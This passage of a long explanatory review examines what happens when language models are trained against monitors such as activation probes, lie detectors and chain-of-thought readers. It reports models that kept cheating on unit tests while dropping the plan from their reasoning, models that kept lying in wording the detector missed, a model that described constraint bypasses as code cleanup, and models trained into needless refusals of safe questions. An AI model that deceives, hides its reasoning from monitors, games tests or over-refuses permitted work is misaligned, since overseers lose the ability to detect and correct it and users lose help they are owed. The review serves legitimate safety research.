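Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found a weaker version of the same contrast outside reinforcement learning. They trained Gemma 3 1B with DPO on pairs labelled by a toxicity probe, so no gradient passed through the probe. The AUROC of the probes used in training stayed at 0.977 to 0.987. In supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.942 to 0.958 with an attached penalty and 0.974 without the penalty. New probes reached at least 0.957. The attached penalty hardly changed behaviour, with 35% of answers toxic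 instead of 38%. All of these results come from one seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy.

Wehner and Fritz also found that new probes reached only 0.770 when a text classifier chose the DPO pairs, much less than when a probe chose them. If this holds up in more runs, training on text alone can also make a trait harder to read from activations. A monitor might then need checking after any training, including training that never used its score.

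### How training can exploit a detached score

In the harmfulness experiment, the detached score was the only reward, so a needless refusal could score as high as a helpful answer. At the checkpoints in the table, the models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of the safe questions.

Longer runs increased this effect. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral for 400 updates and Llama for 1,000. Afterwards, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama, and the harm score was 0.01. But answers to harmful requests had become moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit. When asked for a defamatory article, Mistral replied that it was not a lawyer and strongly condemned illegal activities. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe questions, and Llama only 58%.

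Fel and colleagues conclude that the text still needs a limit on length or KL divergence, even with a frozen reader. Their runs already included a KL term, but Libon and colleagues had designed it to preserve behaviour on ordinary requests, and it did not directly limit the models' responses to harmful ones.

The choice of reader also mattered. When Fel and colleagues forced answers to begin with a compliant phrase, models trained with the frozen difference-of-means reader had harm scores of 0.04 and 0.02, while those trained with frozen probes scored between 0.31 and 0.44. One likely reason is that a probe can rely on clues that happen to separate its training examples, and training the model can then remove those clues without removing all the harm. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) also report that the type of monitor matters and that some monitors fail in stress tests that directly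 reward evasion.

The way the penalty is spread across tokens can also change the result. In these runs, each token's penalty depended on the harm that followed it within a set horizon, with later harm discounted. Harm scores were typically 0.02 to 0.07 with a horizon of 1 to 10 tokens, but were 0.09 to 0.19 with a horizon of 100. A long horizon spreads the penalty over the entire opening of an answer, including words that had little to do with the harm. The choice of horizon did not affect the original probe, so a developer could adjust the horizon to improve behaviour without harming the monitor.

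### When lie detectors produce honesty or evasion

In the harmfulness experiment, nothing rewarded the model for causing harm. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a harder case, in which a lie can receive a higher reward than the truth. Its dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an executive asks about recent problems with an app. The truthful answer is that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer is that nothing happened.

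Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They then simulated human labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it. For these labellers, an undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train the language model with GRPO.

Suppose the detector catches 70% of lies and the model lies without trying to avoid it. The average reward is

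0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1

which is well below the 1 that the truth earns. Lying pays only if the model tells lies that the detector tends to miss. GRPO found such lies. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of the lies in the dataset, the trained models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. They almost always evaded the detector used in training.

The models evaded the detector through their wording. The detector scored each answer using the original model's activations, so changes to the trained model's activations could not affect the score. In one extreme case, every answer opened with a note about responding with caution and then referred vaguely to initial reports. Scoring answers with a frozen model therefore doesn't guarantee that training will remove the trait. If undetected lies earn more reward than the truth, training can preserve the lying and change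 only its wording.

Three conditions made honest models more likely:

- **A more sensitive detector.** When the detector caught more than 90% of lies, GRPO produced mostly honest models at all three sizes tested, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The reward model then saw few undetected lies, so it had little chance to learn what they had in common.
- **A stronger KL penalty.** This penalty kept the model close to a reference model that seldom lied. At a detection rate of about 70%, deception approached zero as the penalty increased. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.
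- **Less exploration.** DPO, which never tries out the model's own answers, produced deceptive answers less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, whatever the strength of its KL penalty.

Comparing GRPO with DPO is informative because both used the same labelled examples. With GRPO, the model generated eight answers to each question and received a reward for every one, so it could learn which kinds of lie worked. With DPO, it had to learn this from one pair of answers per question. DPO's advantage here comes partly from being worse at maximising the reward, and a developer may not want that weakness for the rest of the task.

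The original detector could still partly distinguish lies from truthful answers, even after training had defeated its threshold. In one run, 93% of the model's answers were lies. Almost all of these lies scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored much higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. The developer would first need a reason to distrust the old threshold, such as results from a separate test of whether the answers were true.

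False alarms may create another problem. Normally, a more careful labeller reviewed every answer that the detector flagged. In a preliminary test, Cundy and Gleave skipped this review and penalised flagged answers automatically. Deception rates were similar to those with review at moderate detection rates, but rose again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. The detector then also flagged many truthful answers, which may have helped the reward model learn what triggers it.

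These results explain part of the disagreement between the experiments. In Countdown, honest play could earn as much as cheating, so a penalty was enough to favour honest play. In the harmfulness runs, the model gained nothing from harmful answers. Cundy and Gleave kept a reward for undetected lying, and the lying often survived. A developer therefore needs to know both how accurate the monitor is and how much reward the trait still earns when the monitor misses it.

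The lie-detector study used one dataset and simulated labellers, so the exact detection rate at which models turn deceptive may not carry over to other settings. Larger models could raise or lower that rate. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion, so fewer lies would go undetected. But when Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more precise labels, as a stand-in for a more capable one, models trained with GRPO needed a more sensitive detector to stay honest. Larger reward models might also learn which lies a detector misses from fewer examples.

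## What training on chains of thought has shown

In the best-known case of a model getting past a monitor during training, the monitor was a second language model that read the first one's chain of thought, rather than a probe or a trait direction. People often cite this case when arguing about persona monitors, but written reasoning differs from activations in ways that affect both how easily training circumvents a monitor and how easily a developer can detect that this has happened.

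### Why written reasoning can serve as a monitor

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A monitor can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

A chain of thought is informative partly because the model needs it. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do for each token, so it has to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation and read them back. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), language models can do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only in this way. The text is also informative because models write down things they don't need to. For example, a model may mention that it is about to skip a test. Researchers call these two reasons necessity and propensity.

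The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A common measure, also used in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), multiplies the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one that flags everything scores 0.

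Even without any penalty, a chain of thought is an incomplete record. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave models hints to the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures may overstate the problem, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Zaman and Srivastava, whose work Exame also covers, found that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

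Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a simulated security test by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the action log and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The published figures do not include the number of cases. Nobody has explained the increase, but one possibility is that a plausible justification makes a suspicious action look acceptable.

### What happened when OpenAI penalised the reasoning

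Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained an OpenAI reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini to write code that passed unit tests. Flaws in the setup let the model take two shortcuts on many tasks. It could make the program exit before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that made the testing software skip them. The model learned to use both, and it often wrote the plan down in its reasoning first.

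The monitor was GPT-4o, which is less capable than the model it monitored. It caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the model's actions. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper that tested other tasks, also reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

Baker and colleagues then lowered the model's reward when the monitor found reasoning about cheating in its chain of thought. After a small amount of this training, the model cheated less and solved more tasks properly than one trained without the penalty. An experiment that stopped there would have looked successful. With further training, the model went back to cheating at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating, and the monitor flagged almost none of it.

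A small calculation shows how one reward can produce both stages. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and earns 1 when it does, so its average reward is 0.2. Cheating always passes the tests and earns 1, but a flag from the monitor takes that 1 away. If the monitor flags 95% of the cheats that the model writes about and 5% of those it doesn't, the averages are:

| Attempt | Average reward |
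|---|---|
| Honest | 0.20 |
| Cheating, with the plan in the reasoning | 0.05 |
| Cheating, with no mention of it | 0.95 |

At first the model mentions nearly all of its cheating. If only 1% of cheats go unmentioned, cheating earns an average reward of 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.06, less than honest work, so training favours honesty. But whenever the model happens to cheat without mentioning it, that attempt earns far more than the others, and the update makes such cheating more likely, until eventually it takes over. The reward depends only on passing the tests and on reasoning that the monitor accepts, and unmentioned cheating achieves both.

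The incentive is the same as in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector study, where undetected lies earned more reward than telling the truth. The example also suggests that the second stage should not occur if honest attempts earn about as much reward as unmentioned cheating, as they could in the Countdown game, because training would then give the model little incentive to abandon them.

### Reasoning can change when nobody grades it

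Drori and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that showing the reward code only the final answer does not fully protect the reasoning. They describe two ways that training on the answer can also change the reasoning before it.

One route runs through the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. The model first samples its reasoning and then an answer that depends on it, so the update has two parts:

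update = reward × (slope of log p(reasoning) + slope of log p(answer, given the reasoning))

The reward changes the probability of both the reasoning and the answer, even if it depends only on the answer. Suppose that answers containing a disguised shortcut lose reward, and that they usually follow reasoning that plans the shortcut. Training then makes that reasoning less likely too. If the model can reach a similar shortcut that the answer monitor accepts, without mentioning it in its reasoning, training removes the plan from the reasoning but leaves the shortcut in the answer.

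The other route is through the weights. Because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, a model that learns to make its answers look acceptable may start writing its reasoning in the same style. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had already warned of this effect. It also described a less direct one, in which human raters see the reasoning, their preferences shape a reward model, and that reward model later trains systems without access to any reasoning.

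Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each route. The first applies the output penalty only to the second part of the update, so it no longer affects the reasoning tokens. The second uses separate models for reasoning and answering, so changes to the answering model cannot spread to the reasoning model through shared weights. Together, the two gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability than ordinary training.

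Reasoning can also become less informative when training uses no monitor on either the answer or the reasoning. Exame describes another Anthropic experiment, in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed a hint. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and left out the hint. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that pressure to be brief has a similar effect, because the shortest reasoning that solves a task may leave out details that are useful only for monitoring.

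Training a model to reason in character can also lower its monitorability. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of many harmless personas, and the model's average monitorability fell from 0.94 to 0.68.

### How well models can control their reasoning

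Training can reinforce unrevealing reasoning only if the model sometimes produces it. One way to estimate how readily a model can produce it is to ask the model to change its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduces a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a word that the problem naturally calls for. The score, called controllability, is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

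The company reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models from several developers. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum for the same study, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both sources report that most models stayed below 10%. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. One model was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it in its reasoning, noted the mistake and then used it four more times.

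Larger models had somewhat higher controllability scores, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both lowered the scores. In one version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, controllability fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

OpenAI found these results reassuring but noted that direct pressure on the reasoning could still reduce monitorability. This caveat matters for the comparison with Baker and colleagues because the test measures what a model can do on request with its weights fixed, while reinforcement learning can build up a rare habit over thousands of updates. A model that scores close to zero may still learn to leave things out of its reasoning if doing so earns reward.

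### GPT-6 Astra

The reassurance lasted only until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase in controllability is clearest when the chains of thought are of similar length. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed 1.7% of the instructions about its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1% and Astra followed 60.9%. When told not to reason about a trivia question, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. These percentages come only from question-answering tasks and one range of lengths, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ceiling of 15.4%.

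OpenAI also measured how much Astra's reasoning revealed when nobody had asked the model to change it, because high controllability does not show that a model conceals anything in ordinary use. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap came from shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

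In a few tests, the gap remained at greater lengths. One, which resembles a sycophancy test, measured how much a patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to justify them independently. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better than before. In impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more plainly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

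OpenAI does not know why controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The company is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place, and somewhat more confident that changes in architecture were not the cause. The rise is correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. If OpenAI is right about the grading, a monitor can lose much of its value even when developers keep its outputs out of the reward.

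AISI measured this other ability by asking models to answer mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, but the increase weakens the argument from necessity, because a task that once forced a model to write down its steps may no longer do so.

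AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) bases this on tests the institute runs before models are released. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models did this when explicitly told to, and that the report has no figures on how often it happens in normal use.

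### What developers do with reasoning text

OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a wider policy of not training against monitors that read either reasoning or activations, and listed two exceptions.

The first concerned supervised fine-tuning, where filters with access to the reasoning had screened some transcripts from earlier models. The second was a technical error that gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The code with access sometimes included preference models, which rate how good a response looks. The same error affected Claude Opus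 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know how much this accidental grading changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it thinks the grading plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Its effect cannot be isolated because there is no otherwise identical model trained without the error. The episode does show that a policy of not grading the reasoning can fail unnoticed for several models in a row.

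Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that simple checks would have caught the error. One is to inspect the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. Another is to change only the reasoning in a finished episode and recompute the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, it must depend on the reasoning. The same check would work for a persona monitor that a developer means to keep out of training.

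The article's author suspects that ordinary training on outputs is a bigger reason than the error why Claude models might reveal less in their reasoning, because the models do not sharply separate reasoning from answering and sometimes reason in the answer. He also expects such pressure to affect mostly the model's propensity to write things down. The model would stop mentioning things it had no need to write, but would not become much better at solving hard problems silently.

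Some researchers instead want to train models to reveal more in their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* concentrates this training on the least informative chains of thought. A second term in its objective limits how much training can change which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without such a limit, a model could keep its reasoning readable while attaching new meanings to the words, much as a trait can move to a new direction while the old probe's score stays low.

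### Where written reasoning is easier to circumvent

When only the final answer earns reward, written reasoning and activations are both intermediate steps, and training reinforces whatever versions of them lead to a good answer. But a penalty on written reasoning changes the model through a different mechanism than a penalty on activations does.

A chain of thought is made of sampled words, and gradients cannot flow back through the sampling. A penalty on reasoning therefore works like a detached score, because the model has to happen to sample reasoning that doesn't reveal the trait before training can reinforce it. With an attached score on activations, training can follow the gradient to lower the score directly, so in this respect such a monitor is easier to circumvent.

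A trait is also easier to hide from a monitor that reads written reasoning, because the model can leave out the sentence that reveals it. If the task is easy enough to do without working it out in words, the omission does not hurt performance. An activation monitor does not face quite the same problem, because a model that gives in to some users and corrects others must represent whatever distinguishes the two cases somewhere in its computation. Training can move that information to another direction or layer, but cannot delete it entirely and keep the behaviour.

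This difference matters especially for persona traits, because a model can agree with a user's false claim, flatter, or make a malicious remark without long reasoning. Developers therefore get little protection from the model needing to write its reasoning out. A monitor that reads the reasoning has to rely on the model's habit of mentioning such things, which training seems to change most easily. Reward hacks vary more in how much reasoning they need. Skipping a test takes one line of code, while finding an unknown flaw in a complicated grading system may take pages of working.

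A detached score on final answers lies between the two. In the harmfulness experiments by Fel and colleagues, a frozen copy of the model scored the same text that a user would receive, so the model could change its score only by changing its answers. A penalty on reasoning applies to text that is separate from the behaviour the developer cares about, so one can change without the other.

The type of monitor may explain less of the difference in results than it seems to, because the experiments also differ in how much reward the model got for showing the trait when the monitor missed it. Baker and colleagues kept rewarding undetected cheating, while most of the experiments that successfully penalized activation scores had no such competing reward. A fair comparison would require training the same model twice on tasks where cheating is rewarded more than honest work, once with a penalty on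 its reasoning and once with a penalty on its activations.

### Where circumvention is easier to find

After a monitor fails, a developer has a better chance of restoring detection with activations than with written reasoning. The developer can fit a new probe to the activations. In the harmfulness experiments, new probes fitted after training with attached penalties could detect harm about as well as the original probes had before training. A more careful reader of written reasoning can recognize a euphemism, such as Astra's references to tidying code, but can't recover reasoning that the model left out.

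A model's activations may still contain information that its written reasoning omits. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts from behavioural testing, Anthropic's interpretability tools found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. Such findings show that the model represented the possibility of a test, but not that this changed its behaviour.

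However, a language model can read a chain of thought without the labelled examples needed to refit a probe. It can also detect problems that nobody thought to look for, such as a plan to delete files, which a probe for sycophancy would miss.

Written reasoning is also easier than activations to test for hidden meaning. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved them just as well, which suggests that it was not storing information in the exact choice of words. From this and other evidence, the company concludes that the reasoning may omit something important, but that if a topic is missing from the text, the model is probably not working through it in many sequential steps. Activations can't be tested this way, because nobody can paraphrase a vector without already knowing which of its features carry meaning.

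Chain-of-thought monitors and activation monitors can both become less effective after training that never uses them. Pressure on final answers can make reasoning less revealing. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments, new probes were much worse at detecting toxicity after the model was trained on pairs selected with a text classifier. That result comes from a single run of a small model, while the evidence on reasoning now includes frontier systems. In response to Astra's decline, OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives. Developers may therefore come to rely more on activation monitors just as they start to learn how well those monitors work after ordinary training of frontier models.

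## The case for keeping monitors out of training, and the replies

The more a developer relies on a monitor, the more it loses if training makes that monitor unreliable. Many safety researchers therefore think developers should keep monitors out of training altogether. They argue that optimising against a monitor makes it a worse measure, that repeatedly removing the faults it finds selects for models whose faults it misses, and that a monitor which has influenced training can no longer serve as an independent test. Each argument could hold without the others, so each needs its own reply.

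### Where the rule comes from

An early statement of the case appears in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky says that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. MIRI's 2025 revision, *AGI Ruin*, keeps the conclusion: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky does not say how large each part is, and much of the later debate is about that question.

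Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned the warning into a rule after OpenAI's experiment with penalised chains of thought. A model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers study M with a technique T. Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on X, never on M or T. He argues that developers rely on T to detect misbehaviour, and that training on it destroys this ability where they need it most.

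The AI industry has adopted a weaker norm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommended that developers, all else equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Some researchers go further than Mowshowitz. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an overview of the debate, cites John Wentworth, who objects even to training against judgments of a model's outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

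If Wentworth is right, ordinary fine-tuning has the same flaw as training on a probe. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom the overview quotes, draws the opposite conclusion from the same similarity. He argues that all alignment training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour developers want. By convention, developers may train on behaviour but not on chains of thought. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow such training for behaviour and forbid it for internals, and thinks that whether to train on internals depends on facts researchers don't yet have. He also expects internals to help with requirements that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

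### Whether a penalty must ruin the monitor

Experiments support the claim that optimisation degrades a monitor much more when the score is attached than when it is detached. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, the forum author williawa (2026) accepts Yudkowsky's statement and builds a defence on this difference. Training methods may reduce a trait and a monitor's reliability at very different rates, so a developer should look for methods that greatly reduce the trait but only slightly reduce the monitor's reliability.

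The defence of training against monitors starts from how reinforcement learning works. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and cheats in 16 of them. An accurate probe catches 15 of the cheats and flags no honest attempts, leaving 16 honest attempts and one cheat unflagged. Training reinforces the unflagged attempts, so nearly all of its effect is to make the model more honest. If the probe's score is instead attached, meaning that gradients flow through the probe into the model, the easiest change is to shift the activations slightly, because reward hacking probably depends on many parts of the network while the probe reads a single direction.

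However, these proportions describe only the start of training. If cheats that the monitor misses get more reward than honest work, their share can keep growing, as it did when OpenAI penalised written reasoning. The defence is therefore strongest where honest behaviour gets as much reward as the trait does. There, a penalty that can be evaded can still work, provided gradient descent finds the intended behaviour easier to learn than evasion.

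Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* adds some evidence to the experiments described earlier. It reports a project in which a hallucination probe, run on a frozen copy of the model, supplied the reward. The company says the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. It also concedes that naive ways of training on a probe teach the model to fool the probe.

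williawa thinks the defence would probably fail against a superintelligence that actively reasoned about how to defeat the probe. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that training on a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is.

### How removing known faults favours hidden ones

A monitor's score affects which behaviour survives training even when no gradient flows through the score. Mowshowitz quotes a joke by the researcher Davidad in which Frog puts a chain of thought in a "stop_gradient" box, named after the command that blocks gradients, and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure.

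A small calculation shows how this pressure builds up. A hypothetical model has 100 faults, 99 of which the monitor can see. In each round, the developer removes 90% of the visible faults, while 10% of the hidden faults disappear, only by accident.

| Rounds of removal | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 45% |
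| 3 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 88% |

After three rounds, most of the remaining faults are hidden, but less than one fault is left on average, so removal has clearly helped. The outcome is worse if further training between rounds rewards the surviving faults and brings the total back to 100 each time. The hidden share still rises to 88%, but the model now has about 88 hidden faults, up from one. The danger therefore comes from alternating removal with training that makes the faults grow back.

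Training can favor behavior that a monitor misses even if the model is never penalized for what the monitor flags. Developers often use a monitor to find flawed training tasks, then repair them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI researchers warn that repairing only the flaws a monitor reveals could create a slight evolutionary pressure towards reward hacks that the monitor can't find. They had seen no evidence of this effect.

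A commenter on williawa's post proposes a careful way to make such repairs. The developer watches an internal measure of reward hacking and stops training if the measure rises. The developer then looks for tasks the model has only just started to solve, reads the answers and identifies the loophole. After closing that loophole in every similar task, the developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the hacking began and resumes training. The model never gets a reward for escaping the monitor, so a hidden hack could survive only by chance.

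This procedure weakens the selection argument because a repaired task stops rewarding both the visible hack and any hidden version that uses the same loophole. The argument still applies to hacks that use other loopholes if the monitor misses them. The developer will then see a flat curve and take it as good news.

Developers also can't easily avoid all pressure on their monitors. Drori and colleagues found that training on final answers can change the reasoning behind them. Mistakes can add pressure too. Besides the error that affected Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research lists an earlier one that exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to the training signal near the end of its training. Anthropic also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not made avoiding this a clear priority. A strict ban is therefore hard to follow, and in practice developers have to judge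 how much pressure they can tolerate.

### The monitor as an independent test

Even if a monitor stays accurate after a developer trains a model against it, the developer still has to confirm this. A low score from that monitor can't confirm it, so the developer needs evidence from another source, such as a monitor that never influenced training.

MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes a hypothetical developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. 90% of the ideas would produce a misaligned model instead. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A misaligned model that fails the test would need only a tiny change to its weights to pass.

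If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects training to make that tiny change, so that models that would have been detectably misaligned become undetectably misaligned. The chance that a passing model is aligned then stays at 10%. If the developer instead saves the test for the end and throws away each model that fails, the chance rises to 50%, because out of 100 runs, 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass.

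The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, while the 10% figure is a guess about how gradient descent would behave. MacDermott also admits that real developers use earlier test results to choose their next idea, rather than picking it at random, so they can gradually fit their methods to the test. He thinks this is a much smaller problem in practice than training on the test directly.

His example depends heavily on a good test and a reasonable supply of good ideas. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. More independent tests would help. In the original example, passing a second one with the same accuracy would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

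Another objection is that the ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way, so discarding the failed runs leaves the chance that the passing model is aligned at 10%. A long series of failures should make the developer more pessimistic about its next pass, but simple resampling doesn't account for this. MacDermott agrees that discarding matters only if some of the ideas work and others don't.

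*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, expresses the choice in terms of odds:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

In MacDermott's example, the pre-test odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1. Training on the test could reduce the ratio to 1, which would make the test useless. But the developer would do just as well if the same training raised the pre-test odds to 1 to 1. MacDermott assumes that training doesn't raise them at all, and the reply is that this has to be shown.

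The reply also gives a reason why training on a test might make the intended values more likely. A weak model may be unable to fool the test, so early in training the easiest way to pass could be to acquire those values. If they persist as the model becomes more capable, the early training has helped, even though the finished model could fool the test. The reply compares this with tests of character that work on children but not on adults. The argument holds only if values stay fairly stable during later training, which is uncertain.

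### Discarding flagged runs or training them

An example with invented numbers shows how much hiding a developer could tolerate. Of 100 training runs, 20 produce a model with a bad trait. A monitor flags 90% of the bad models and 5% of the good ones, so it flags 18 bad models and 4 good ones.

If the developer discards the 22 flagged models, 78 are left, of which two (2.6%) are bad. Suppose instead that the developer trains all 100 against the monitor until it flags none of them, and that this removes the trait from half of the 18 flagged bad models but only hides it in the other half. Those nine models and the two that the monitor had originally missed are still bad, so the developer is left with 11% bad models instead of 2.6%, none of them flagged.

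Training does better only if hiding is rare. Let h be the share of the 18 that hide the trait. The two policies leave the same proportion of bad models when

(2 + 18h) ÷ 100 = 2 ÷ 78

which gives an h of about 3%. Another way to see this is to suppose that the developer replaces each discarded model with a fresh one that passes the monitor. The 22 replacements include 22 × 2.6%, or about 0.56 bad models. Training is better if it leaves fewer than 0.56 of the 18 bad models with a hidden trait.

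No experiment with language models has yet come close to showing that h is below 3%. In the Countdown game, the penalties suppressed cheating in all three runs of each kind, but that result would be likely even if training hid the trait in a tenth of runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%, researchers would need about 100 runs with no hiding. The rate also depends on the task. In Cundy and Gleave's study, most models kept lying when the detector missed enough lies, so a rate of 3% would be far too optimistic there.

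The example leaves out the cost of discarded runs. The developer pays for an average of 1.28 runs (100 ÷ 78) for each model it keeps. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so the average is 5.6 runs. In a scenario from the reply to MacDermott, each training run costs $10 billion, and a company might discard several before abandoning the approach. A company that can afford only one run has to choose between training the flagged model, releasing it as it is and releasing nothing. Replacing a flagged model costs much less if the company can return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat only the fine-tuning.

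It also leaves out several effects of training. A penalty might remove the trait from the two bad models that the monitor missed, which would favour training. It might also damage good models, for instance by making them refuse harmless requests. And a trait that survives training against a monitor may be harder to find by other means, so counting a model with that trait the same as any other bad model could understate the harm.

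Finally, real models are rarely simply good or bad. When a commenter on williawa's post offered a similar calculation, williawa replied that this was the wrong way to analyse the problem. A single model behaves well sometimes and badly at other times, and a penalty changes how often it does each. This view suits a trait like sycophancy better than a count of bad runs. The count is more suitable for a hidden goal that a model either has or lacks, where a single miss could be very harmful.

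### Separate monitors for training and testing

A developer could train against one monitor and keep another for the final test. Goodfire suggests dividing interpretability tools this way. Tools used during training must take little compute because they run constantly, but a test before release happens only once, so it can use slow, compute-heavy methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model's internals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reaches a similar position and treats deciding which measures to use for which purpose as the main practical question.

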